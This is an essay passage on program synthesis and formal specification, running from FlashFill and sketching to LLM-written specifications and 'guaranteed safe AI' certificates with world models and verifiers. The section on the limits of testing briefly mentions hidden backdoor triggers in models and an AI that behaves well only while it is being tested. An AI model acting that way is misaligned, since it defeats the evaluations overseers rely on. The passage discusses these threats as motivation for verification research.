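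Partial specifications are also much more useful for checking programs than for deriving them, because a synthesis system can omit anything the specification doesn't require. Given only the lock rule, it could return a driver that never uses the lock or the disk. Industry could therefore find partial specifications worth the money and still have no use for deductive synthesis.

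## The view that examples should replace formal specifications

One example of a correct output restricts a program even less than the lock rule does, because it covers a single input. Yet Microsoft Excel includes a synthesis tool that starts from examples. In *programming by example*, the user supplies a few inputs with the right outputs, and the tool looks for a program that reproduces them. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017), in a survey also called *Program Synthesis*, explain that researchers turned to examples because deductive synthesis needed a complete specification, which in many cases "proved to be as complicated as writing the program itself". They add, much as Brooks did, that users often don't know everything they want until they start working with a programmer or a tool.

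*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) also looked at how people already specify small programs. On Excel help forums, most users who wanted a program gave the experts examples. One user needed to extract phone numbers from long lines of text. An expert suggested taking the 12 characters after the first "]", but another line had no bracket. The next suggestion was to take the three characters before the first hyphen and the eight after it, which failed on a line containing the name GEDA-MARY. The third program looked for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters, and worked on the whole spreadsheet.

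The third program would also accept letters in place of digits, but this affected no line in the spreadsheet. The user needed a program that was correct for the lines in one file, whereas deductive synthesis requires one that is correct for every input the precondition allows.

### How FlashFill finds a program

Gulwani's prototype led to Flash Fill, a feature of Excel 2013 that Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call a first mass-market product for this kind of programming. Researchers usually spell it FlashFill.

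The tool searches only programs written in a small language of text operations. Each program joins pieces of text that are either fixed or copied from the input. It locates a copied piece by its surroundings, for example "from the start of the last word to the end". The language also has loops and a choice between cases, but Gulwani left out some common pattern-matching operations to keep the search fast.

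Given one example, the tool collects every program in the language that reproduces it. For the example "John Smith" → "Smith, J." there may be millions, so the tool stores them as a graph. The graph has a node for each position in the output and an edge from each position to every later one. Each edge represents a piece of the output and lists all the ways to produce that piece. Every path from the first node to the last describes a set of programs. "Smith, J." has nine characters, so 45 edges cover all 256 ways to cut the text into pieces. The lists on the edges save even more space, because a path of four edges with 50 entries each stores only 200 entries but represents 50⁴, or 6.25 million, programs.

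When the user adds another example, the tool builds a second graph and keeps the programs that appear in both. If no program appears in both, it splits the examples into separate cases and looks for a condition that tells them apart, such as whether the input contains a comma. It tries to use as few cases as possible, because a program with a separate case for every example could reproduce them all without working on the other rows.

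Finally, the tool ranks the remaining programs and runs the top one. Gulwani's rules rank programs higher if they have fewer pieces, copy text instead of using fixed text, and define positions by the start or end of the input. These criteria can conflict. A program that always returns the fixed text "Smith, J." has only one piece, but it is useless for anyone else's name.

### One example, several programs

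The following four programs all reproduce the example "John Smith" → "Smith, J.":

| Program | John Smith | Jane Brown | Mary Ann Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| last word, comma, first letter, full stop | Smith, J. | Brown, J. | Jones, M. |
| second word, comma, first letter, full stop | Smith, J. | Brown, J. | Ann, M. |
| last word, then the fixed text ", J." | Smith, J. | Brown, J. | Jones, J. |
| the fixed text "Smith, J." | Smith, J. | Smith, J. | Smith, J. |

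If the user adds the example "Jane Brown" → "Brown, J.", it rules out only the last program. "Mary Ann Jones" is a much better input because all four programs give different results for it. If the user gives "Jones, M." as the output, only the first program remains.

The user can't easily know which name to choose without seeing the programs, but the tool can find it. FlashFill's prototype applies all the remaining programs to every name in the column and highlights each name on which they disagree. It computes the possible outputs from the graph, without running millions of programs one by one. Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012) note in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* that checking every result in a large spreadsheet is cumbersome, and highlighting shows the user where to look.

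An input on which two programs disagree, although both fit the examples so far, is called a *distinguishing input*. A tool can also construct one when there is no spreadsheet to search. According to Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, Jha and colleagues introduced this method in 2010. A logic solver looks for programs p and q and an input i such that:

p and q reproduce all the examples, but p(i) ≠ q(i).

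The user supplies the right output for i, which eliminates at least one of the two programs. The solver then looks for another input on which two of the remaining programs differ. If none exists, all the remaining programs behave identically. For programs that manipulate bits, this process took seven examples on average.

The remaining programs may still all be wrong, because the language may not contain the right one. Highlighting has the same limitation. If only the first program in the table remains, the tool turns "Vincent van Gogh" into "Gogh, V." and doesn't warn the user, because it has no second result to compare.

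Gulwani deliberately considered only inputs in the user's spreadsheet. If every name in it has two words, the first two programs in the table give the same results, and a question about Mary Ann Jones would waste the user's time. If the user planned to run the program on next month's list, the question would be worth asking. For people who want a reusable program, Gulwani, Harris and Singh describe a different mode in which the tool shows several candidate programs and can use distinguishing inputs to explain how they differ.

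### How many examples people need

Gulwani tested the prototype on more than 100 problems from help forums and the Excel team. One round was usually enough when the first examples covered every format in the column. No problem needed more than four rounds or ten examples. These benchmark runs show how quickly the tool can find the right program, but not how reliably ordinary users notice a wrong one.

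Better ranking later reduced the number of examples needed. Singh and Gulwani took problems with many examples and counted a program as correct if it reproduced all of them. They trained a ranking function to put at least one correct program above all the incorrect ones. The 2017 survey reports that this function needed 1.44 examples per problem on average, compared with 4.18 for a rule that prefers the smallest program. One example was enough for 74% of the problems. A user who gave one example and checked nothing else would have got a wrong program for about a quarter of the problems.

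How often people accept wrong programs depends on how they check the results. Mayer and colleagues compared several ways of checking in FlashProg, a tool that extracts data from text files. When FlashProg found two plausible results, it could ask the user which was right. Users who were asked these questions finished faster and made fewer mistakes than users who checked in other ways, such as by reading the program. The survey doesn't give the error rates, so it doesn't show how many wrong programs users still accepted when they were asked.

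Users can't always tell that a program is wrong by checking its results. One of Gulwani's colleagues, Ben Zorn, wanted to count visits to web pages in a "pictures" directory. He gave examples that kept the number of visits for those pages and replaced it with 0 for others. The tool's results were all correct, but instead of looking for the word "pictures", its program checked whether the address contained six slashes, which happened to be true only of the picture pages. The same program would ignore a page placed directly in the pictures directory, since its address has only five slashes, and would count a page in a subdirectory of "pubs".

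Users also make mistakes in their examples. One user typed "Kimberley, J." as the output for Kimberly Jones. The other examples fitted a simple program, and the tool found no condition that would justify treating this row differently, so it suggested "Kimberly, J." instead. It could detect the error only because it had other examples to compare with.

### Sketches and grammars

Programmers can give a synthesis tool more information than spreadsheet users can. *Program sketching* (Solar Lezama, 2017) describes a method in which the programmer writes a partial program, called a *sketch*, that sets out the strategy and leaves the details to the tool. The programmer must also specify what the finished program should do, either by writing assertions or by supplying a simpler program whose behavior it must match.

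Ilya Sergey's lecture slides on program synthesis give an example in which the task is to mark the rightmost 0 in a binary number, so that 0010 0101 becomes 0000 0010. A loop that examines one bit at a time is easy to write. A programmer might suspect that a few arithmetic and bitwise operations would be faster, without knowing which ones. The sketch therefore allows any small combination of such operations and requires it to agree with the loop. The tool finds:

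(not x) and (x + 1).

If x is 0010 0101, then "not x" is 1101 1010 and x + 1 is 0010 0110. Both have a 1 only in the second position from the right, which is the correct answer.

The tool finds this by *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*. A search procedure proposes an expression that works on a few inputs. A verifier then looks for an input for which the expression and the loop give different outputs. If it finds one, the tool adds it to the examples and searches again. The tool therefore learns from examples, as FlashFill does, but the loop supplies the correct outputs, so no person has to. Sketch, the system that introduced this method, guarantees agreement only within bounds on the size of the problem.

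In syntax-guided synthesis, the user supplies a logical formula and a grammar that defines which programs the tool may consider. Alur, Bodik and colleagues (2013), in *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, use this small formula as an illustration:

f(x, y) = f(y, x) and f(x, y) ≥ x.

If the grammar allows only sums of x, y and constants, no program satisfies the formula. If it allows comparisons and "if" but no addition, one solution is "if x ≥ y then x, otherwise y", which returns the larger of x and y.

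The formula is too weak for someone who wants the larger number, though, because it also accepts the larger number plus 1. The second grammar has no addition, which rules this out, but it still allows a program that returns the largest of x, y and 5. The 2017 survey avoids the problem by also requiring the result to be x or y. So a grammar can hide a fault in a formula without removing it, and the fault may reappear when somebody extends the grammar.

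A grammar can also express requirements that a formula about inputs and outputs can't, such as Alur and colleagues' example of multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices with only seven multiplications. But a grammar mainly makes the search easier, since the user still has to write the whole formula. Sketching does more to make specifying easier, because programmers can use a language they already know. Like Burstall and Darlington's method, sketching works best when a simple, slow program exists.

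| Method | What the user supplies | What the result is sure to match |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive synthesis | a formula | the formula, for every allowed input |
| Syntax-guided synthesis | a formula and a grammar | the formula, for every allowed input |
| Sketching | a partial program, with assertions or a simpler program | the assertions or simpler program, within the tool's bounds |
| Programming by example | a few inputs and outputs | those inputs and outputs |

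### What users gained and gave up

An example is a small formal specification. If a user gives the example of changing "John Smith" to "Smith, J.", the precondition is that the input is "John Smith" and the postcondition is that the output is "Smith, J." Gulwani proves that every program FlashFill returns reproduces all the examples, and therefore meets its specification. But this specification doesn't cover any other name. For those, FlashFill relies on its ranking to guess what the user wants, and no proof shows that the guess is right.

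For sorting, the single example [3, 1, 3] → [1, 3, 3] rules out the program that always returns the empty list, which "y is in order" accepts. It also exposes the mistake in "strictly increasing". But it accepts a program that returns [1, 3, 3] for this input and the empty list for all others. Examples are therefore better at revealing errors in a formula than at replacing it. Later tools make use of this. TiCoder, for example, asks users about tests written by a language model.

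For many spreadsheet tasks, the weak guarantee is good enough. Rishabh Singh, one of Gulwani's colleagues, needed a line of code for each country's dialling code and expected typing them to take about an hour. Given two examples, the tool filled in more than 200 rows in less than a minute. He needed only those rows, and a person can skim 200 similar lines for mistakes.

A cash machine is a much worse fit, because its designers would need examples for every combination of errors. Sergey notes that examples are hard to write for complex programs and data structures, and that they can't express requirements such as speed. A finite list of examples also can't express Microsoft's lock rule, which must hold every time the driver runs.

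FlashFill's success can't show whether specification or search had been the greater obstacle, because Gulwani removed both at once. People used synthesis once specifying took little effort, which seems to support the sceptics, but he had also chosen a language small enough for the tool to search in under a tenth of a second on average. Search remained a serious obstacle for larger programs. In 2017 the best tool for shortening programs could explore a space of 10⁷⁹ candidates, while finding an expert's version of MD5, a standard function for computing checksums, would have meant exploring 10⁵⁹⁴³.

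A natural-language prompt to a coding model is even easier to write than a set of examples and can describe far more kinds of program, but a verifier can't check a program against it. Unless the user adds tests, there isn't even FlashFill's guarantee that the program works on the given examples. In Sergey's slides, a user asks a tool called Regel for a text pattern that accepts numbers with up to 15 digits before the "comma" and up to three after it. The user's examples of numbers to accept, such as 12345.1, contain a full stop instead, and Regel used the full stop. If it had followed the words alone, it could have produced a pattern that rejected every decimal the user wanted to accept.

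## The view that language models remove the cost of specifying

A language model can translate a prompt into a formula that a verifier can use. If the translation is good enough, people get both the convenience of plain English and the guarantee of a formal specification.

Several researchers expect language models to make formal specifications more common, though their claims differ. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested *vericoding*, in which a model receives a formal specification and writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it. They imagine a future in which people write "only specs", but they didn't test how well models write the specifications. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, so that the challenge moves to defining the specification correctly. Leonardo de Moura, who created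 Lean and Z3, makes a similar forecast in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), in which specification becomes "the core engineering discipline". Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research wants models to do much of the specifying too, and argues in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that they can turn what a user means into specifications that a machine can check.

Jackson and Wing estimated that a proof costs ten times as much as the specification. If so, free proofs would cut the combined cost by 91%, even if language models wrote none of the specification. The remaining 9% could still be more than a project can afford.

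Kleppmann says writing a specification is "vastly easier and quicker" than writing the proof by hand. That is probably true, but the sceptics compared specifications with programs, not with proofs. De Moura, however, says a specification is easier to write than an optimised program. He suggests that the user and the AI write a simple, slow program together and use it as the specification. This would suit ShardStore's index, but not the shop's shipping prices.

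### Fluency in formal notation

Flener expected notation to keep most programmers away from formal specifications. Models have changed this, since they can write Lean or Dafny for people who can't. De Moura describes an experiment in which Claude, a general-purpose model, converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean and proved this theorem with minimal human guidance:

for all data smaller than 1 GiB and every compression level, decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

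Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* gives a more cautious assessment. It reports that the model handled many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager".

The zlib theorem is useful as a guarantee but far too weak as a complete specification. A "compressor" that returns its input unchanged meets it, if the decompressor does the same. Claude's version also passed zlib's existing tests, which presumably rule out such a compressor. The theorem also has a size limit, so it guarantees nothing for a 2 GiB file. The limit is there because it helped Claude finish the proof, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it.

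Fluency removes most of the cost of specifying only if translation was most of the cost. For the cash machine it wasn't, because most of the work was deciding what should happen in each case. *Position* (2026), a paper on why natural language shouldn't fully replace formal languages, describes the limit in terms of information. The user has an output Y in mind and writes a description U, and the model produces an output Ŷ from U. If the model learns about Y only through U, then:

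I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; U),

where I measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose the user wants one of eight equally likely designs, and the description narrows them to four. It has supplied one of the three bits needed, so the model can't expect to pick the right design more than a quarter of the time.

This often does no harm, because the user would be happy with any of the four. A model can also infer many of the user's missing details from how cash machines usually work, but it can't infer what a particular shop charges for a foreign parcel.

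### Reading a specification instead of writing one

If models write the specifications, people mainly have to read them. Kleppmann imagines AI agents translating between formal and natural language, and considers the risk of losing subtleties "manageable". De Moura also expects models to explain specifications in plain language to non-experts. Reading a specification is usually quicker than writing one, but it can replace writing only if readers notice the mistakes.

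Lahiri gives an example in which expert readers missed a flaw in a specification. GPT-4 wrote the specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, and the result to contain no repeats. Reviewers labelled it "strong", although the empty list always satisfies it. A plain-English version might not have helped, because "every element of the result is in both lists" sounds like a description of the common elements. The reader has to notice the missing requirement that every element in both lists must be in the result.

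*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this kind of reading on 62 people. Each participant saw 30 positions in a game of capture the flag, each with a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. On average they were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

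The participants did worst on specifications that allowed blue to lose, where they were wrong more often than right. Presenting the formula as English text made no significant difference, although many people preferred it. Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but were just as confident when they were wrong.

The participants were new to the task and were judging somebody else's rules for a game. A user who reads a specification of their own wishes has an advantage over them, and can ask a model questions. But *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found that even trained people made errors when translating temporal logic to and from English. According to Siu and colleagues, those people tended to do well when translating formulas into English. So a reader may understand what a formula says and still miss a bad outcome that it allows. A model could help more by showing such an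 outcome, for example the empty list, than by paraphrasing the formula.

### Asking about unclear cases

A model can also ask the user what a request means. In Lahiri's example, the request is to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. With one question, the model can find out whether the user wants [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which leaves out any number that was repeated.

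Twenty independent yes-or-no choices give about a million possible specifications, but twenty answers are enough to pick one. The model still has to find the right twenty questions. TiCoder chooses questions much as FlashFill's prototype does, by finding inputs on which candidate programs disagree, so it can miss a misunderstanding that all the candidates share.

Models must also detect requests that make no sense. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tested ten small models that turned operators' requests into measurable targets for a computing service. With instructions alone, the models rejected between 0% and 80% of the 195 invalid requests in the test. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, the four strongest models rejected almost all of them.

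The best models then caught every request with contradictory limits, such as utilisation below 40% and above 80%. Twelve other requests required a service to run both at the edge of the network and in the cloud. No model rejected any of these when given only instructions, and none rejected more than ten with any setup. Larger models would probably do better.

Reasoning also made most of the weaker models too cautious about valid requests. This matters for the optimists' argument because a model that questions everything gives the work of specifying back to the user. The user must also be able to answer the questions. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) reports that natural-language feedback made generated specifications substantially more faithful, but the result depended on the quality of the feedback as well as on the model. At a bank, nobody may yet have decided what a cash machine should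 do if the line fails halfway through a withdrawal. A question can prompt someone to decide before the machine is in use, but it can't supply the decision.

### Failed proofs as warnings

De Moura argues that trying to prove a program correct improves the specification. Tests that share a wrong assumption with the code won't expose it, but a proof has to state the assumption, and the proof attempt may fail because of it. He cites Veil, a verifier built on Lean. Veil's developers used it to verify Rabia, a protocol that lets several computers agree on a value, and found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification that two other tools had missed.

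Better provers make such failures more informative. Suppose that 10 of every 100 specifications are impossible to meet. A prover that succeeds on half of the other 90 fails 55 times, and 18% of those failures come from a bad specification. If it succeeds on 95% of the 90, it fails 14 or 15 times, and 69% of those failures come from a bad specification. Veil can also produce a sequence of events that breaks the property, so the user doesn't have to guess why the proof failed.

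All this helps with specifications that no program can meet, but not with ones that are too weak, like "y is in order" for sorting. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of their machine-translated specifications and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Some had lost a condition in translation, while others came from incomplete specifications written by people. A faster prover would not have exposed these flaws, because the trivial programs do meet the specifications as written.

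Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, compared proof attempts with human review. Their system wrote two versions of each postcondition for a set of programming exercises, one in ordinary logic and one that a computer could run on test cases. They then tried to prove that the two versions agreed. An expert also reviewed 300 of the exercises. Fourteen had errors in their specifications:

| Who or what found the error | Exercises |
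|---|---|
| Expert review only | 9 |
| Both review and the proof attempt | 3 |
| The proof attempt only | 2 |

In the nine cases that only the expert caught, the proof had succeeded because both versions contained the same mistake. Wang and colleagues also proved that the programs for all 300 exercises were correct, which exposed only one further error. The specifications had already passed tests and checks by language models, so the easiest errors were probably gone. Even so, proof attempts found about a third of the specification errors, including the two that the reviewer missed, so they are worth running in addition to a review.

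### From tests to whole languages

The optimists' remaining argument is that people can spend effort only where reliability requires it. Lahiri describes a range with four types of specification. For the user who wants [1, 3, 4], the first three could look like this:

| Type | Example | Method of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4] | Run the program on chosen inputs |
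| Code contract | Assertions in Python: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every such number is in the result | Evaluate the assertions whenever the program runs |
| Logical contract | The same condition in a language such as Dafny or Verus | Prove it for all allowed inputs |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description of a network message format | Generate a correct program from the description |

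The code contract in the table is Lahiri's own, and it rules out the misreading [1, 2, 3, 4]. It also accepts [1, 1, 3, 4] and [4, 3, 1], because it doesn't limit how often a number appears in the result or fix the order. These gaps may not matter if the aim is only to exclude a likely misunderstanding. But translating the same condition into Dafny and proving that the program meets it wouldn't fix either one. A logical contract gives better evidence than a code contract that the program meets the condition, but it doesn't bring the condition any closer to what the user intended.

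A domain-specific language is a small language for one kind of task. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, in which models translate the documents that define internet protocols into 3D, a language for message formats. A compiler then produces memory-safe parsers in C or Rust that provably match the 3D description. The system has produced parsers for 20 standard formats. As with SQL, the language is designed once and used for many programs.

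Lahiri sees the four types as complementary. A team can start with a few tests where a prompt is ambiguous, and add stronger specifications only where failures would be expensive. This is close to Jackson and Wing's advice, except that models would do much of the writing. Lahiri admits that the early results come mainly from benchmark problems, and asks what a postcondition would mean for a machine learning pipeline.

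This plan works well if the parts that most need reliability are also easy to specify. Max von Hippel, who co-wrote *Secure Program Synthesis*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, is very sceptical that they are. A commenter had told him that specification is easy "if you carve reality at the right points", giving the example of a sandbox, an environment meant to contain what a program can do. Von Hippel replied that the proposed specification would exclude all web access, because any web access can have side effects. AI companies want to train models to browse the web, so they would never use such a sandbox. He thinks most systems that look easy to specify would have the same problem once they had to meet commercial needs.

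### Complete texts and incomplete intentions

Lahiri distinguishes *autoformalization*, the machine translation of informal text into formal statements, from what he calls *intent formalization*, which turns informal user intent into checkable specifications. Autoformalization, in his usage, starts from a complete text and tries to preserve everything in it, so a translation of a theorem fails if it omits one condition. Intent formalization often starts from a prompt that leaves a lot unsaid, and may cover only the properties that people are most likely to misunderstand. For "remove duplicates", a single test may be all the user needs.

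By this distinction, 3DGen is closer to autoformalization, although Lahiri includes it in his range. The people who wrote the protocol standards had already settled most of the details, so 3DGen's success is weak evidence that models can specify a product from a short prompt.

A person is still needed even when the text is complete. If the text is ambiguous, a faithful translation has to follow the reading the user intends, and *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that only the user knows which reading that is.

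Lahiri concedes that intent formalization has "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", and calls validation the central bottleneck. Automated checks can reduce the number of questions the user must answer, but they can't decide what the user wants. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI, suggests that more capable models may not remove this limit, since "Wanting isn't obviously a thing you can outsource."

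Some systems don't even have a single user to ask. De Moura points out that a specification for a voting system or a medical device contains value judgements, and that somebody has to decide what "correct" means. Making the specification formal and public doesn't settle disagreements about those judgements, but it lets people see what was decided.

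## The proposal to guarantee AI safety by proof

Some AI safety researchers want to write public, formal specifications for AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name *guaranteed safe AI* to a family of proposals with three components. A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. A *world model* describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *verifier* produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, and others can check this certificate.

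A specification for sorting needs no world model, because its postcondition mentions only the input and the output. Safety usually depends on what happens after the program produces its output. Whether a dose of insulin is safe depends on the patient's body, so a proof that the dose is safe has to include some description of the body.

### What a certificate claims

In a simple form, the certificate makes this claim:

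for every P that m allows, P(π violates φ within n steps) ≤ ε.

The policy π is the AI's rule for choosing an action from everything it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and gives the possible next states and observations with their probabilities. If the modellers are unsure of the probabilities, m can allow several sets of them, and the claim has to hold for every such set P. The specification φ separates acceptable histories from unacceptable ones, and n is the number of steps the certificate covers. The highest acceptable chance of a violation is ε, which Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society choose by collective deliberation.

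The claim is only about the model, so if m leaves something out, the certificate can be valid while the AI causes harm in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If a policy provably never violates φ in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, then the policy is safe in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in a million and n is 100,000, this bound is about 90%, so a proof of perfect safety in the model may leave about a 10% chance of failure.

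A verifier can check the whole policy in advance or check each proposed action before it is carried out. Either way, the guarantee doesn't depend on how developers trained the AI or whether they understand it.

### A controller for a small power grid

Consider a grid that should run at 50 Hz. The frequency falls when customers use more power than the generators supply, and rises when they use less. Once a second, a neural network decides how much a large battery should push the frequency up or down. Let x be the deviation from 50 Hz. With numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, the engineers write:

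```
specification:  −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 at every second for a year
world model:    next x = x + u + d, where −0.1 ≤ d ≤ 0.1
controller:     u = −x/2 + e, where −0.15 ≤ e ≤ 0.15
```

Here u is the effect of the battery, and d is the effect of everything customers and generators do in that second. The model allows d to take any sequence of values in the range rather than predicting it, which is how Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour that nobody can predict accurately. The engineers trained the network to halve the deviation every second, and e is its error. A verifier has to prove that e stays within its limit for every x between −0.5 and 0.5, because testing a sample of values could miss one where e exceeds it.

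The certificate is a proof that if x is within the limits now, it will be within them a second later. Substituting u gives x/2 + e + d as the next value of x, and its absolute value is at most 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.5. So a grid that starts within the limits stays within them, and in this model ε is 0.

On a real grid, the safe states form a much more complicated region than "between −0.5 and 0.5", and finding a suitable region by hand may be hopeless. *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme that Ammann directs, proposes training neural networks to find such certificates. Finding one may take a lot of computation, but a small, trusted program can check it with very little.

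The specification above is too weak if the controller can also disconnect customers. The controller could keep the frequency within limits by cutting off a whole district whenever demand rises, much as the empty list satisfies "y is in order". The specification needs a second clause that limits disconnections. The world model also wrongly assumes that the battery can always deliver u, so the proof would still be valid for a controller that drains the battery within an hour.

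Ammann's plan therefore includes certifying the combination of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. On this grid, the monitor could calculate d from each change in frequency. If d exceeded 0.1, the model would be wrong and the backup would take over. The main controller can give the backup time to act by staying well inside the limits. If e = 0 and the frequency starts at exactly 50 Hz, the deviation never exceeds 0.2. One shock of 0.4, four times the largest the model allows, would then still leave the frequency within limits. A network with the full error of 0.15 might not leave that margin.

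### Weaker and stronger versions

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The levels are not equivalent across components.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Ad hoc tests |
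| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models by human scientists | Natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logical formulas in which neural networks recognise some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
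| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in all possible worlds | Parts that AI drafts and humans audit | The same search, also using the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Such sampling, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
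| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The grid example has a world model that experts could audit (level 3), a specification of one limited property (level 3) and a proof that people can read (level 10). Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people don't have to read a proof if they trust the program that checks it, and that program can be only a few hundred lines long.

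Engineers can write a world model by hand for an aircraft controller, but probably not for an AI that deals with the whole economy. For such systems, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a program, or that a system could learn many possible models from data and track its uncertainty about which is right. They expect modelling the environment to be easier in some domains than understanding the AI, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. This resembles Green's claim that tests are easier to write than programs.

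The learned models are still mostly a research goal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for agents that learn world models a verifier can analyse, and cites early work in which researchers could measure the error of the simplified model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable world models as a research direction but calls them "challenging to construct".

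### Why they don't rely on testing

Dalrymple and colleagues want to keep testing as one method among several, but argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also give a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which cryptography can make hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A sufficiently capable AI might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

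A clean test record is also limited evidence of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, and infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That inference is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of passing such a test. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence takes about three million miles without an intervention. Even then, the result applies only to similar conditions, which may change as other drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them.

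World models can have the same problem. Suppose the grid's engineers admit that d may occasionally exceed 0.1. If they treat any second in which it does as a possible violation and want ε to be 0.1% per year, they have to show that this happens less than about once in 1,000 years. No grid operator has records that long, so they would need another argument, perhaps one based on the size of the largest power station that could fail. But the certificate states the assumption openly, so a regulator can challenge it.

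Dalrymple and colleagues hope AI safety can make the kind of progress that civil engineering made. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the modern rate is below 0.4% per decade. They attribute the improvement to better theory. But bridge engineers had the advantage of a safety specification that consists mostly of requiring the bridge to stay up.

### Where the specifications would come from

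In narrow domains, engineers routinely write safety specifications, such as that a robot must not hit anything or that a drone must stay within a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues add that specifying a whole system can be easier than specifying its parts. A formula for "this image contains a pedestrian" is hard to write, but a rule against collisions needs only the positions of the car and the people around it.

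A general chatbot is much harder to specify. A rule against harmful advice needs a definition of harm and a world model detailed enough to predict the advice's effects. If the rule instead covers only advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, developers need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. They could use something measurable in place of harm, but a measure that works in ordinary situations may fail once a capable AI optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

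Researchers have also tried to learn specifications from data about human preferences. Usually, several specifications fit the data equally well, and for most kinds of data, no amount would narrow them to one. FlashFill has a similar problem, but its user can check the results for the rows that matter.

Another option is to set limits that deliberately forbid more than necessary, which avoids having to define harm. For example, a specification could require that the AI have no incentive to influence anything outside its task. The grid operator might forbid all disconnections, even though briefly disconnecting one factory could sometimes prevent a blackout.

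Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help draft specifications. It could propose and criticise them, and find cases on which two candidates differ, as FlashFill's prototype does with programs. For the grid, it could describe a cold evening on which the controller disconnects a district to keep the frequency up. This satisfies the specification "the frequency stays within limits" but violates a version with a clause about customers, and the operator can easily say which version is right.

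People would still have to audit the result. Ammann expects these audits to become the main source of trust as AI takes over the proofs. Her programme funds tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, as well as work on how groups with different preferences could agree on acceptable risks. Critics doubt that any of these methods will work for a general AI. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the AI should do.

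### Starting from the hardware

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that building AI to provably satisfy human requirements is the *only* path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. Both later became co-authors of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, which more cautiously says that the approach "may be necessary".

Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs didn't cover. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to begin with simple devices, such as sensors, memory and processors, and prove from physics that each one meets its specification or reveals that someone has tampered with it. Engineers would then combine these devices into larger systems, and the proof for each system would rely on the proofs for its parts.

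Even an AI that nobody understands could run on such infrastructure, because it would have to supply a safety proof with every action it recommends. Where possible, Tegmark and Omohundro would also replace neural networks with ordinary verified code, either by having AI write it or by extracting the algorithm a network has learned. As an example of where this might stop working, *The Singapore Consensus* notes that a physicist can usually write down a rocket-steering algorithm she has discovered, but not the algorithm by which she recognises her mother.

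Some of the early products they propose avoid the hardest specification problems. Examples include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time, and a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. The synthesiser needs no model of disease if it only has to block a fixed list of sequences. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious version that blocks any sequence that could harm human health, which requires a world model that covers how molecular structures cause disease.

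### ARIA's programme

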